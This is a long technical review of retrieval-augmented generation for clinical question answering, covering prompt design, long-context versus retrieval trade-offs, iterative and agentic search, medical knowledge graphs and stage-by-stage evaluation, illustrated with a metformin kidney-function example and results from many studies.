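Prompt wording affects how much a model relies on the passage rather than its own knowledge. Wu and colleagues compared two instructions for GPT-4, one to rely strictly on the passage and one that allowed it to use its own judgement. The looser wording made GPT-4 less likely to follow the passage, especially when it was confident in its own answer. A strict instruction suits the metformin system, because the label should override what the model learned about creatinine. But it also makes the model more likely to repeat an error in the corpus, so the documents have to be current and correct.

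Wu and colleagues also had the model answer with and without the passage, then chose the answer to which it had given the higher probability relative to its usual range. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, on a test with far more false passages than a normal corpus would contain. However, the rate at which it kept a wrong answer despite a correct passage also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. This makes the method a poor choice for a clinical system, whose answers need a source.

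### Instructions for citing and declining

Besides telling the model to use the passages, the prompt should tell it to cite a passage after each statement, so that the doctor can see which source supports which claim. The prompt should also give exact wording for declining to answer when the passages lack the evidence, and for declining when the question is outside the system's purpose, such as a request about a child in a tool built for adults.

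A prompt for the metformin question might look like this, with the label's wording shortened:

> You help doctors check prescribing rules for adults in the United States. Answer in at most four sentences, using only the passages below.
>
> After each statement about a drug, give the identifier of the passage that supports it. Do not cite a passage that is merely on the same topic.
>
> Check whether the patient already takes the drug. If the question does not make this clear, give the rule for each case.
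>
> If the passages do not contain the answer, write "The passages do not answer this question" and name what is missing. If they answer only part of it, answer that part and name the rest. Do not fill gaps from memory.
>
> If two passages disagree, report both with their dates.
>
> If the question is not about prescribing for adults, write "This question is outside the scope of this tool."
>
> **P1.** Metformin label, section 2.3, kidney function. US, effective 26 February 2025. Do not use below an eGFR of 30. Starting is not recommended at an eGFR between 30 and 45. If a patient already taking metformin falls below 45, weigh the benefit and risk of continuing.
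>
> **P2.** Metformin label, section 2.1, adult doses. US, effective 26 February 2025. The starting dose is 500 mg twice a day or 850 mg once a day.
>
> Question: Should a patient with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 38 start metformin?

A good answer would be:

> Normally not, because the label does not recommend starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45 (P1). The passages do not cover which drug to use instead.

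The answer omits the starting dose in P2 because the patient should not normally start the drug. If the search had found only P2, the right output would be "The passages do not answer this question", followed by a note that the rule on kidney function is missing. The builder should also test that case by deleting P1 from the prompt.

Software can enforce part of the citation rule. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) had models return the answer and the identifiers of its supporting excerpts together in a fixed format, and discarded any identifier that was not in the prompt. This catches invented citations, but a separate check is needed to determine whether a real passage supports the statement.

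Refusal is harder to enforce. Akinrele and colleagues included 286 questions based on something the patient's record did not support. Four small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) handled only 15% to 34% of these correctly on average, depending on how the researchers selected the text. Larger models may do better, but every test set should include questions that the corpus can't answer.

### Whole guidelines in the prompt

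Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a builder can sometimes skip the search and put the whole document in the prompt. This removes the risk of retrieving the wrong passage. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a system that reads several full guidelines at a time, partly to avoid splitting documents and compounding search errors. The paper describes tracing the system's recommendations back to the source as an open problem.

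Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues, in *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, compared the two approaches on a guideline for treating concussion in children. GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions and cited the recommendations it used.

| Text in the prompt | Required recommendations cited | Citations that were required | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole guideline | 100% | 100% | 45 seconds |
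| Top 5 recommendations | 47% | 79% | 25 seconds |
| Top 3 recommendations | 36% | 100% | 25 seconds |

The result favours supplying the whole guideline, but the retrieval system had little chance of matching it. Three correct citations covered only 36% of the required recommendations, so a typical question probably needed about eight. The researchers also reconstructed the list of required recommendations from an earlier chatbot's answers and clinicians' comments on them, so the list may be incomplete. Even so, a small fixed k is clearly a poor choice for questions that draw on many parts of one guideline.

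Long prompts cost more than short ones, but prompt caching can reduce the extra cost. The provider stores its processing of text that many prompts share, such as a guideline, and charges less to reuse it. A study of German stroke guidelines, *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, suggests that caching and longer prompts may make retrieval unnecessary for a small number of documents.

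### Whole patient records in the prompt

Patient records are a harder test because they are long and repetitive. Myers and colleagues compared retrieving passages with using the most recent notes on three tasks, each using 200 hospital stays from one US health system. The stays averaged 74,000 to 108,000 tokens of notes, depending on the task. The software split the notes into passages of 128 tokens and retrieved the top 20, 40 or 60. The table shows o4-mini's scores out of 100.

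| Task | 60 passages (up to 8,000 tokens) | Latest notes, up to 8,000 tokens | Latest notes, up to 64,000 | Latest notes, up to 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List imaging procedures | 73.5 | 22.2 | 68.2 | 77.0 |
| Date each antibiotic | 58.6 | 55.3 | 66.0 | 61.1 |
| Name the main diagnoses | 39.8 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 41.3 |

The last column is the fairest comparison, since 8,000 tokens of recent notes cover only the end of a stay. On imaging, retrieval scored 95% as high as the long prompt with about a ninth of the text in an average stay. On antibiotics, the score fell when the limit rose from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, so more text did not always help. The methods scored about the same on the diagnosis task, perhaps because doctors differ in which diagnoses they list as important. The other two models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, gave broadly similar results. Myers and colleagues did not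 report prices, but providers usually charge by the token.

Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, tested newer models and estimated the cost. They used 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients, many with very long records, and measured the share of expected facts in each answer. One set-up filled the prompt with as many recent notes as the model could accept. Another used an embedding search to select about 50,000 tokens.

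Across the nine models, retrieval matched or beat the long prompt while using about 330,000 fewer tokens per question. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices, that would save $837 over the whole test, or about $1.65 per question. The paper reports reductions of 69% in tokens and 86% in cost. These percentages are inconsistent if cost is proportional to input, so the dollar saving is the clearer guide. Cheaper models gained the most in accuracy. For example, the share of expected facts rose by 18 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

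The long prompt found 16 percentage points fewer of the expected facts when the oldest necessary fact lay more than 180,000 tokens back, while retrieval showed no significant drop. In one case, retrieval found a 2019 lung function test that the long prompt had missed. Compared with single-source questions, questions that combined several visits lowered scores by 13 points for retrieval and 12 for the long prompt. Even the best set-up omitted about a fifth of the expected facts. Some omissions may have been reasonable, because scores rose when the researchers accepted other valid answers.

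Akinrele and colleagues tested four small models on synthetic conversations based on hospital records, comparing retrieval limited to 7,000 tokens with the full history. For the two models that could accept every history in full, retrieval improved accuracy by only about 2 points on answerable questions, but raised it from about 13% to 28% on unanswerable ones. Average accuracy on answerable questions showed a larger gap, at 63% with the best retrieval method and 45% with the full history. That average includes one model that failed to produce a valid answer to most questions when given the full history, and another that could not accept the longest histories.

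Other studies differ on whether retrieval is more accurate. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that retrieval did better on every task, while *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* finds that both approaches reached the same limit on cancer records.

### When retrieval is still worth having

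Retrieval is necessary when the corpus is larger than the model can accept, as with PubMed or a hospital's full set of protocols. It also helps with very long patient records, systems that answer thousands of questions a day, and cheaper models that handle long prompts poorly. A doctor can also check a short list of labelled passages more easily than a citation to a 50-page guideline.

If everything relevant fits comfortably in the prompt, the builder should try including it all first, particularly when a complete answer draws on many sections. The two methods also work together. For the metformin patient, the software could search the hospital's collection for the right label and put all of its dosing and kidney sections in the prompt. It could then add the latest eGFR results and current prescriptions directly from the patient's record.

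## Searching in several steps and searching knowledge graphs

A single search can only use what is in the question, and some questions leave out the term that would find the answer. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions*, give an example from MedQA. A 67-year-old man with bladder cancer had his first chemotherapy a week ago and now has ringing in his ears and hearing loss. The question asks how the drug responsible works against the cancer, but doesn't name the drug. With one search, GPT-3.5 found no passage that identified it and replied that it could not determine the answer. With repeated searches, the same model answered correctly:

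| Search | Query (shortened) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does the chemotherapy drug for this cancer work? | The passages don't say |
| 2 | What side effects do drugs for this cancer have? | A list without hearing loss |
| 3 | Which of these drugs can cause this hearing loss? | Cisplatin |
| 4 | How does cisplatin work? | It cross-links DNA |

The last query depends on the result before it. Rewriting the question before a single search would have helped only if the model could already identify the drug as cisplatin. The metformin question needs one search, but once the doctor knows not to start metformin, the natural follow-up is which drug suits an eGFR of 38, and that needs another search.

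### Follow-up questions

The system that found cisplatin is called i-MedRAG. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and writes one or more queries.
2. For each query, an ordinary RAG pipeline retrieves passages, and the model writes a short answer from them.
3. The software adds the query and its answer to a list, but leaves out the passages to save space.
4. The model reads the list and writes new queries. This repeats for a set number of rounds.
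5. The model answers the original question from the list.

In the last step, the model works only from its own short answers, so an earlier mistake looks like any other evidence. A clinical version should keep the passages behind each answer so the doctor can open them.

| Model and test | No retrieval | One search | i-MedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MedQA | 65.0% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-3.5, medical part of MMLU | 72.9% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
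| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 64.7% | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical part of MMLU | 77.2% | 78.1% | 78.4% |

The gains were larger on MedQA, where the questions describe whole cases. On MMLU's simpler questions, accuracy levelled off or fell after one or two rounds. The single-search pipeline used the same models but far less computing, with one model call per question. By the steps above, the cisplatin case took nine (four to write queries, four to answer them and one for the final answer). Xiong and colleagues did not test whether a vote across nine single-search answers would have done as well.

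The gain may not carry over to newer models. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) compared several methods on MedQA, all using DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Method | Accuracy | Searches | Seconds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 77.5% | 0 | 2.5 | 714 |
| One search | 77.1% | 1 | 3.2 | 2,265 |
| i-MedRAG | 74.8% | 9 | 8.8 | 21,517 |
| SEMA-RAG | 90.0% | 3.4 | 9.5 | 19,488 |

Here i-MedRAG used 30 times as many tokens as the model alone and scored lower. SEMA-RAG divides the work among several agents and stops searching when the evidence seems sufficient. It scored higher than i-MedRAG with slightly fewer tokens, so its advantage didn't come from using more tokens. However, it used almost nine times as many tokens as the single search.

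There are two reasons for caution. The paper counts only three model calls for i-MedRAG's nine searches. The original method needs more, so the paper may have tested a different version. The score without retrieval also looks low for a 2025 model, given that GPT-4 reached 90.2% with Medprompt in 2023.

Searching repeatedly can use fewer tokens than searching once if each search returns less text. On a medical dataset in *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026), an iterative method used 14% as many tokens as plain RAG, which put about 50,000 tokens of context in each prompt.

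### Deciding when to search

*Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Jeong, Sohn and colleagues, 2024) describes Self-BioRAG, a model trained to decide whether to search and to grade what it finds. Alongside its answer, the model writes labels called reflection tokens, which mark whether a search is needed, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the answer, and how useful the answer is on a scale of 1 to 5.

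GPT-4 labelled 5,000 training examples, and the team trained a "critic" model on them. The critic then labelled a larger set, of which the team kept 84,000 examples to train the model that answers questions. For each new question:

1. The model estimates the probability that it needs to search, and searches if this is above 0.2.
2. The retriever takes ten passages each from abstracts, full articles, guidelines and textbooks. A reranker keeps the best ten overall.
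3. The model scores each passage by how probable the favourable labels are, then answers using the best one.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Self-BioRAG averaged 46.5% on three sets of exam questions, against 40.7% for plain RAG with Llama 2 and 39.3% for Llama 2 alone. This was not a fair test of self-critique, because the plain RAG model had no medical fine-tuning and room for only one passage. When the researchers removed Self-BioRAG's components one after another, removing the reflection tokens lowered the score by 1.3 points, and removing the medical training examples, the last step, lowered it by 2.9.

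Letting the model decide when to search also made little difference on average. It scored 44.8% when it never searched, 46.2% when it always did and 46.5% when it chose. But on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, it scored 47.2% when it always searched and 42.1% when it chose. The model searched for only about one question in ten, which would leave most answers without a source. Jeong and colleagues did not report how much time was saved by searching less often.

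### Agents that choose between sources

An agent chooses its own next step from a list of tools. The prompt describes the tools, and the model writes a command to use one. The software pauses the model, runs the command and adds the result to the prompt. The model then either chooses another tool or gives its answer.

For the metformin patient, an agent could fetch the latest eGFR and prescriptions, search for the drug label, and then look in the hospital's guidelines for an alternative. If every patient needs those steps, a fixed pipeline can run them more predictably. Agents are more useful when the steps vary from case to case.

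Agents also need more computation. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compared them, on questions from outside medicine, with a fixed pipeline that already rewrote queries and reranked passages. The agents used 3.3 times as many input tokens and took 1.5 times as long. Most of the delay came from the model calls. Searching took at most 5% of the fixed pipeline's time, so a faster index would hardly help.

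A medical example is Deep-DxSearch, a diagnostic agent that Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*. The agent can look up the typical symptoms of 16,371 diseases, match a patient against 155,442 past cases, or search PubMed, Wikipedia and textbooks. It writes out its reasoning between these steps. The prompt allows one lookup, three matches and two literature searches.

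Before training, the agent used these tools rather mechanically. In 62.8% of common-disease cases, it did one lookup, one match and one search, in that order, and then gave its diagnosis.

### Training an agent to search

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Zheng and colleagues had the agent attempt each case several times and compared each attempt's reward with the average for that case. The reward had these parts:

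| Part | How it works |
|---|---|
| Format | Breaking the format rules reduces the whole reward to zero |
| Variety | The reward shrinks if too many attempts use the same sequence of tools |
| Matching past cases | +0.5 for finding a case with the correct diagnosis, −0.1 per match (at most −0.3); zero if a repeat match changes fewer than two symptoms |
| Literature search | From 0 to 1, depending on how many words the retrieved disease names share with the correct diagnosis |
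| Diagnosis | 0.2 + 0.6 × similarity to the wording of the correct diagnosis + the matching score |

In the final stage of training, the matching and literature scores each had a weight of 0.3 and the diagnosis score had a weight of 0.4. A correct diagnosis without any search earned 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If one match and one literature search both found the right disease, but the agent then gave a completely different diagnosis, it would earn 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.66, about twice as much.

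This strongly encourages the agent to gather evidence, and it seems to work. Without the evidence rewards, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on common diseases and 10.9 on rare ones. But no part of the reward depends on whether the retrieved text supports the agent's reasoning.

The fairest baseline is the untrained agent, which had the same model, prompt and tools:

| Model and test cases | No tools | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
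|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, online consultations (a source used in training) | 9.0% | 19.6% | 49.3% |
| Baichuan-M2, rare diseases at Xinhua Hospital (a new source) | 27.6% | 35.8% | 39.3% |

The benefit of training looks much smaller on unfamiliar data, though the rows use different models and are only roughly comparable. The strongest version, built on MedGemma 27B, scored 46.3% on the Xinhua cases, compared with 45.1% for a multi-agent system without this training.

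Some of the accuracy may also come from past cases that nearly duplicate the test cases. Zheng and colleagues tested this by removing the most similar records. In one test, removing about 1% of the records lowered accuracy on RareBench, a set of rare-disease cases, from 71.4% to 64.3%, although they called the effect of these removals negligible.

The full system took 31.8 seconds per case, compared with 10.2 without tools. Literature search accounted for 12.6 of the 31.8 seconds, including the time a much larger model took to summarise the documents. Agents can also stop too soon. Doctors reviewed 108 failures on rare diseases and found that in 31 of them the agent had settled on a diagnosis without enough evidence.

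Other trained agents can be slower still. *LatentRAG* (2026) found that Search-R1, another agent trained by reinforcement learning, took 16 to 22 times as long as a single search on general questions that need several facts. Search-R1 spent most of the extra time writing out thoughts and queries.

The newer *C-MIG* (2026) bases the reward on the information gained from one search to the next, but scores the whole sequence of searches together because the gain from any one search is small and erratic. With this change, the average score rose by 1.3 points in a model with 3 billion parameters and by 23.3 points in one with 7 billion. The 23.3-point gain is so large that the original training may have failed, or the number may be a misprint.

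*MedAction* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordering medical tests instead of searching documents. A test earns credit only if the model's leading diagnosis afterwards is no further from the correct one than before, as measured on PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph. With a simpler reward, which counted overlap with a list of tests, 15.2% of tests led the model away from the right diagnosis. The new reward cut this to 4.6%.

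### What a knowledge graph adds

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of two entities and the relation between them. Two triples that concern metformin are:

- (dolutegravir, inhibits, OCT2)
- (OCT2, helps remove, metformin)

Dolutegravir is an HIV drug, and OCT2 is a protein that helps the kidneys clear metformin from the blood. The triples form a path suggesting that dolutegravir could raise metformin levels. The software can write the path as a sentence and put it in the prompt. It can also retrieve a subgraph, such as every triple within two links of the drugs in the question.

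An ordinary search would find this interaction, because metformin labels mention it. A graph is more useful when no document names both drugs, or when a patient takes many drugs. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, and software can check every pair for a connecting path. For a differential diagnosis (the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms), the software can follow links from each symptom to diseases and rank the diseases by how many of the patient's symptoms they are linked to.

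### MedGraphRAG

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Graph RAG*, describe a system called MedGraphRAG that builds a graph from a user's documents, such as patient records:

1. A language model splits the documents by topic and lists the entities in each passage, with a type and a short description.
2. The software links each entity to similar ones in medical papers and textbooks, and links those to definitions in UMLS, a large medical vocabulary.
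3. The language model writes the relations between the entities in each passage, which gives every passage a small graph.
4. The model summarises each graph under headings such as symptoms and medication. The software groups similar summaries into broader ones, in up to 12 layers.

The system starts with the broadest summaries and works down to the small graph that best matches the question. It selects the 60 entities closest to the question, adds their neighbours, and pastes the names and relations into the prompt. The model drafts an answer, then revises it using the summaries at each level on the way back up.

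| Model and test | No retrieval | Plain RAG | Microsoft's GraphRAG | MedGraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MedQA | 78.2% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4, checking public health claims | 70.9% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, MedQA | 59.8% | 64.3% | 64.8% | 74.2% |

GraphRAG is a general-purpose system that summarises groups of related entities. All the retrieval methods used the same models and documents, but with GPT-4, MedGraphRAG needs about six calls to produce and revise an answer, while plain RAG needs one. Some of MedGraphRAG's advantage could come from the revision. The documents also included all the evidence published with the claim-checking tests, so a real system would probably gain less on new claims.

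Wu and colleagues also give the example of a patient with both heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. GraphRAG's answer recommended bronchodilators without mentioning that some can worsen heart failure. MedGraphRAG's answer suggested beta-blockers that act mainly on the heart. This takes more account of how the two conditions interact, but the paper goes too far in saying that these drugs manage both, since they treat heart failure and not COPD.

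### A graph of diabetes guidelines

In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 34,672 triples from Chinese diabetes guidelines. Each triple has a quality score based on whether it fits the expected structure, how many models extracted it, how often it appears and whether a person has approved it.

The software finds the entities in each question and follows at most two links from them. It ranks the triples by relevance (60%) and quality (40%) and keeps the top 15. The prompt groups these by quality and instructs the model to treat the lowest-quality ones with caution. The prompt also includes five ordinary passages, which can supply conditions that the triples leave out.

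The researchers tested this on 301 questions with known required facts, using GLM-4-Plus for every version:

| Version | Answers missing the required facts | Answers contradicting the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Graph and passages, with quality in the ranking | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| The same, with quality labels in the prompt | 5.3% | 2.7% |

Without quality scores in the ranking, 8.3% of answers missed the required facts. The comparison is fair because the ranking uses the same model and needs no extra calls. The effect of the labels was not statistically significant. Comparing the full system to one without retrieval can't separate the graph's contribution from that of the passages.

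The test also favoured the graph because the researchers wrote the questions from its triples, so the graph contained every required fact. Even so, 15 of the 16 remaining omissions were retrieval failures, often because the question didn't name the entity where the path began.

### Errors that enter during construction

Few studies check the graph itself, but Hu and colleagues had experts examine 1,888 triples that three models had extracted from a newer edition of the guidelines. The experts found 859 of them wrong. The metformin examples below are hypothetical.

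| Error | Number | What it could look like for metformin |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported fact | 500 | A kidney limit that is not in the guideline |
| Wrong entity | 181 | Confusing metformin with a combination tablet |
| Imprecise relation | 93 | "Forbidden" instead of "not recommended" |
| Missing condition | 57 | "Not recommended at an eGFR of 30 to 45", without "starting" |
| Reversed direction | 28 | "Diabetes treats metformin" |

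Missing conditions are rare but dangerous. In the example above, a patient who already takes metformin might stop it unnecessarily. Checking a triple's structure won't reveal the problem, because the shortened version is still well formed. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that a triple is correct, since all three had extracted 82 of the wrong triples.

Repetition is also weak evidence that a triple is correct. In another diabetes graph, *GraphMERT* (2025) found the same malformed triples recurring across different passages, so a score that rewards frequency could make some errors look more reliable.

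*Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucination rates below 1% for three models on 40 cancer reports. Hallucination rate is a narrower measure than whether every part of a triple is correct, so the two studies may not conflict.

The software also has to merge different names for the same thing. *Less is More* (2025) shows that without this step, searching a graph is no better than searching separate facts. If "Glucophage" and "metformin" remain separate entities, a path that leads to one will miss the facts attached to the other. But merging too freely can combine distinct diseases, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

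### What graphs cost

Some graph systems add very little to the cost of a question, while others add a great deal. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) gives these averages for a medical dataset:

| System | Tokens per question |
|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 954 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1,020 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 4,298 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search | 39,821 |
| LightRAG | 100,310 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, global search | 332,881 |

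Global search uses many tokens because it draws on summaries of the whole graph. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) measured about 2.34 million tokens per question, though the number depends heavily on the set-up.

Building the graph is a separate expense. *RAGU* (2026) estimates that processing 100,000 documents would cost about $10,000 with Microsoft's system and GPT-4o, but about $100 with a small model on rented hardware. The smallest graph in *Structure Over Scale* took 8 minutes and 131 model calls to build, because it allowed only certain types of entity and relation. The paper argues that a graph with about 1,000 readable entities is small enough for experts to check and correct.

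For drug interactions, a hospital could avoid much of the extraction work by starting with a database that pharmacists already maintain. The builder should compare any graph with a plain passage search that uses the same model and a similar number of tokens. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) found that graph methods were usually but not always more accurate than plain RAG in general-domain tests.

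## Testing the pipeline stage by stage

Suppose a system wrongly answers that a patient with an eGFR of 38 can start metformin. If the current label is missing from the corpus, someone has to add it. If the retriever ranked section 2.3 of the label too low to reach the prompt, the search needs to be improved. If the model received section 2.3 but applied the rule for patients who already take the drug, the prompt or model needs to change. The final answer would get the same score in all three cases, so that score can't be used to tell which fix is needed.

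Correct answers can hide faults too. A model that learned the metformin rule in training can answer correctly even when the search returns nothing useful. The builder may notice the broken search only when someone asks a question that the model can't answer alone. If a team changes the retriever and the prompt together and accuracy rises, they can't tell from the final score which change helped.

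Most researchers still don't test the stages separately. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care published between January 2024 and May 2026. Only 47 measured the quality of the search, and 41 checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the answers.

### Measuring the search

To score a search, someone has to mark which passages are relevant to each test question. Suppose experts decide that a complete answer to the metformin question has three must-have statements: starting is not recommended at this eGFR, poor kidney function raises the risk of lactic acidosis, and another drug would suit the patient better. The corpus has four relevant passages, and the search returns these five:

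| Rank | Passage | Relevant? | Must-have statement it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Label, starting dose | No | None |
| 2 | Label, kidney function | Yes | Starting is not recommended |
| 3 | Label, stopping around scans | No | None |
| 4 | Abstract on metformin and weight | No | None |
| 5 | Label, lactic acidosis warning | Yes | Kidney function and lactic acidosis |

Five common measures give these results:

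| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@5 | Share of the top five that is relevant | 2 / 5 | 0.40 |
| Recall@5 | Share of the corpus's relevant passages that reached the top five | 2 / 4 | 0.50 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| nDCG@5 | Quality of the ranking, compared with the best possible one | 1.02 / 2.56 | 0.40 |
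| Coverage@5 | Share of must-have statements that the top five support | 2 / 3 | 0.67 |

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives more weight to relevant passages ranked near the top. A relevant passage at rank *i* scores 1 / log₂(*i* + 1), which is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.39 at rank 5. This search scores 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. A perfect search would put the four relevant passages in the top four places and score 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 2.56.

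If the same two relevant passages moved up to ranks 1 and 2, the reciprocal rank would rise to 1 and the nDCG to 0.64. Precision, recall and coverage would not change, because they don't depend on the order within the top five.

Coverage is usually the most useful measure for a clinical question. If the search returned the kidney section from five different brands of metformin, precision would be 1.00 but coverage would be only 0.33. Recall is hard to measure in a large corpus because nobody can read millions of passages to count the relevant ones. It works best with a small corpus, or with questions written from a known passage. Even so, 32 of the 47 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review used recall, and 23 used precision. Eight averaged the reciprocal rank over all questions, and six used nDCG.

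### The Yale-led expert evaluation

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, November 2025) is the fullest test of the separate stages. The Yale-led team surveyed 29 medical systems and built a typical one, which used MedCPT to search PubMed, Wikipedia, StatPearls, 18 textbooks and a set of guidelines, and gave the model the top 16 passages.

The team used 100 questions that patients had sent to doctors online and 100 case questions in the style of the US licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. The reference answers contained 1,925 must-have statements, which people marked for the patient questions and GPT-4o marked for the exam questions.

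Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements:

| Stage | What the experts judged | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether each passage supported each must-have statement | 30,800 |
| Selection of evidence | Which passages each reference in an answer came from | 26,032 |
| Factuality | Whether each statement in an answer was true | 15,970 |
| Completeness | Whether each answer contained each must-have statement | 7,700 |

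Nine residents and fellows graded the answers. The other nine experts, who judged the passages and references, were medical students or graduates.

**Retrieval.** The search did poorly, especially on the exam questions, whose long case histories contain many details that can mislead a retriever.

| Result | All questions | Patient questions | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages in the top 16 | 22% | 28% | 15% |
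| Questions with no relevant passage in the top 16 | 31% | 25% | 37% |
| Must-have statements that the top 16 supported | 33% | 40% | 26% |

**Selection of evidence.** About 3.5 of the 16 passages for each question were relevant. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones, while Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant. Precision, the share of cited passages that were relevant, was 41% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama. Recall, the share of relevant passages that were cited, was 49% for GPT-4o and 28% for Llama.

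The prompt also allowed references from outside the retrieved passages, which made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. The researchers could not find 13% of GPT-4o's outside references online, or 77% of Llama's, many of which had invented titles or authors.

**Answers.** Every measure fell when the models used retrieval. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
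|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 (from 68.0%) | −1.0 (from 39.5%) |
| Share of statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Share of must-have statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

Kim and colleagues also sorted the must-have statements by what had happened earlier in the pipeline. The next table shows how many of these statements the models included without and with retrieval.

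| What happened to the supporting passage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The search found it and the model cited it | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| The search found it but the model did not cite it | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| The search did not find it | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Answers became more complete only when both search and selection worked. Part of that gain may come from the way the groups were formed, because a model that includes a fact is also more likely to cite a passage for it. The losses in the bottom row are harder to explain this way. With 16 passages in the prompt, Llama left out facts that it had included when answering without any passages.

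Statements were also false more often when the model cited an irrelevant passage. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were true, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o (97.1% and 95.2%).

Some of the errors show how a passage can mislead a model:

- GPT-4o alone judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not fit the case.
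- Asked for the safest single amount of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg. Several retrieved studies had used that as their standard dose, but they were not about the safest amount.
- Asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama described the comic-book character Poison Ivy, because the search had returned pages about the character and a 1992 film.
- Asked how long this year's flu lasts, both models gave the length of the flu season when they used retrieval. Without it, they had correctly described how long one person stays ill.

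### Filtering passages and rewriting the query

Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the two weak stages, search and selection. For search, they had the model draft an answer and used the draft as the query. For selection, they trained Llama on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgements and used it to remove irrelevant passages.

The trained filter was useful but still made many mistakes. It kept 66% of the relevant passages, up from 57% before training, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant, up from 48%. On MedQA, rewriting raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%, with relevance labeled by the filter rather than the experts.

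The researchers tested the combination on five sets of exam questions, using up to 500 questions from each. These are Llama's results:

| Test | No retrieval | Plain retrieval, 16 passages | Filter and rewriting, 16 passages | Largest gain over no retrieval, any k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% | +9.0 |
| MMLU, medical part | 73.8% | 76.4% | 78.6% | +6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part (harder, with up to ten options) | 62.0% | 58.3% | 62.8% | +1.1 |
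| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 62.2% | +12.0 |
| MedXpertQA (very hard specialist questions) | 13.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% | +8.2 |

All the gains in the last column were statistically significant except the one on MMLU-Pro. They are somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers tried six values of k and reported the one that scored best on the test questions. With k fixed at 16, the gain on MedMCQA is 9.4 points instead of 12.0.

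GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It gained nothing on the other three tests, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. The experts did not grade any free-text answers from the improved pipeline, so its effect on factuality and completeness is unknown.

### How far the conclusion holds

The evidence that the search performed poorly is much stronger than the evidence that retrieval made the answers worse. The largest overall fall in factuality or completeness was GPT-4o's six-point drop in fully factual answers, which amounts to 12 answers out of 200.

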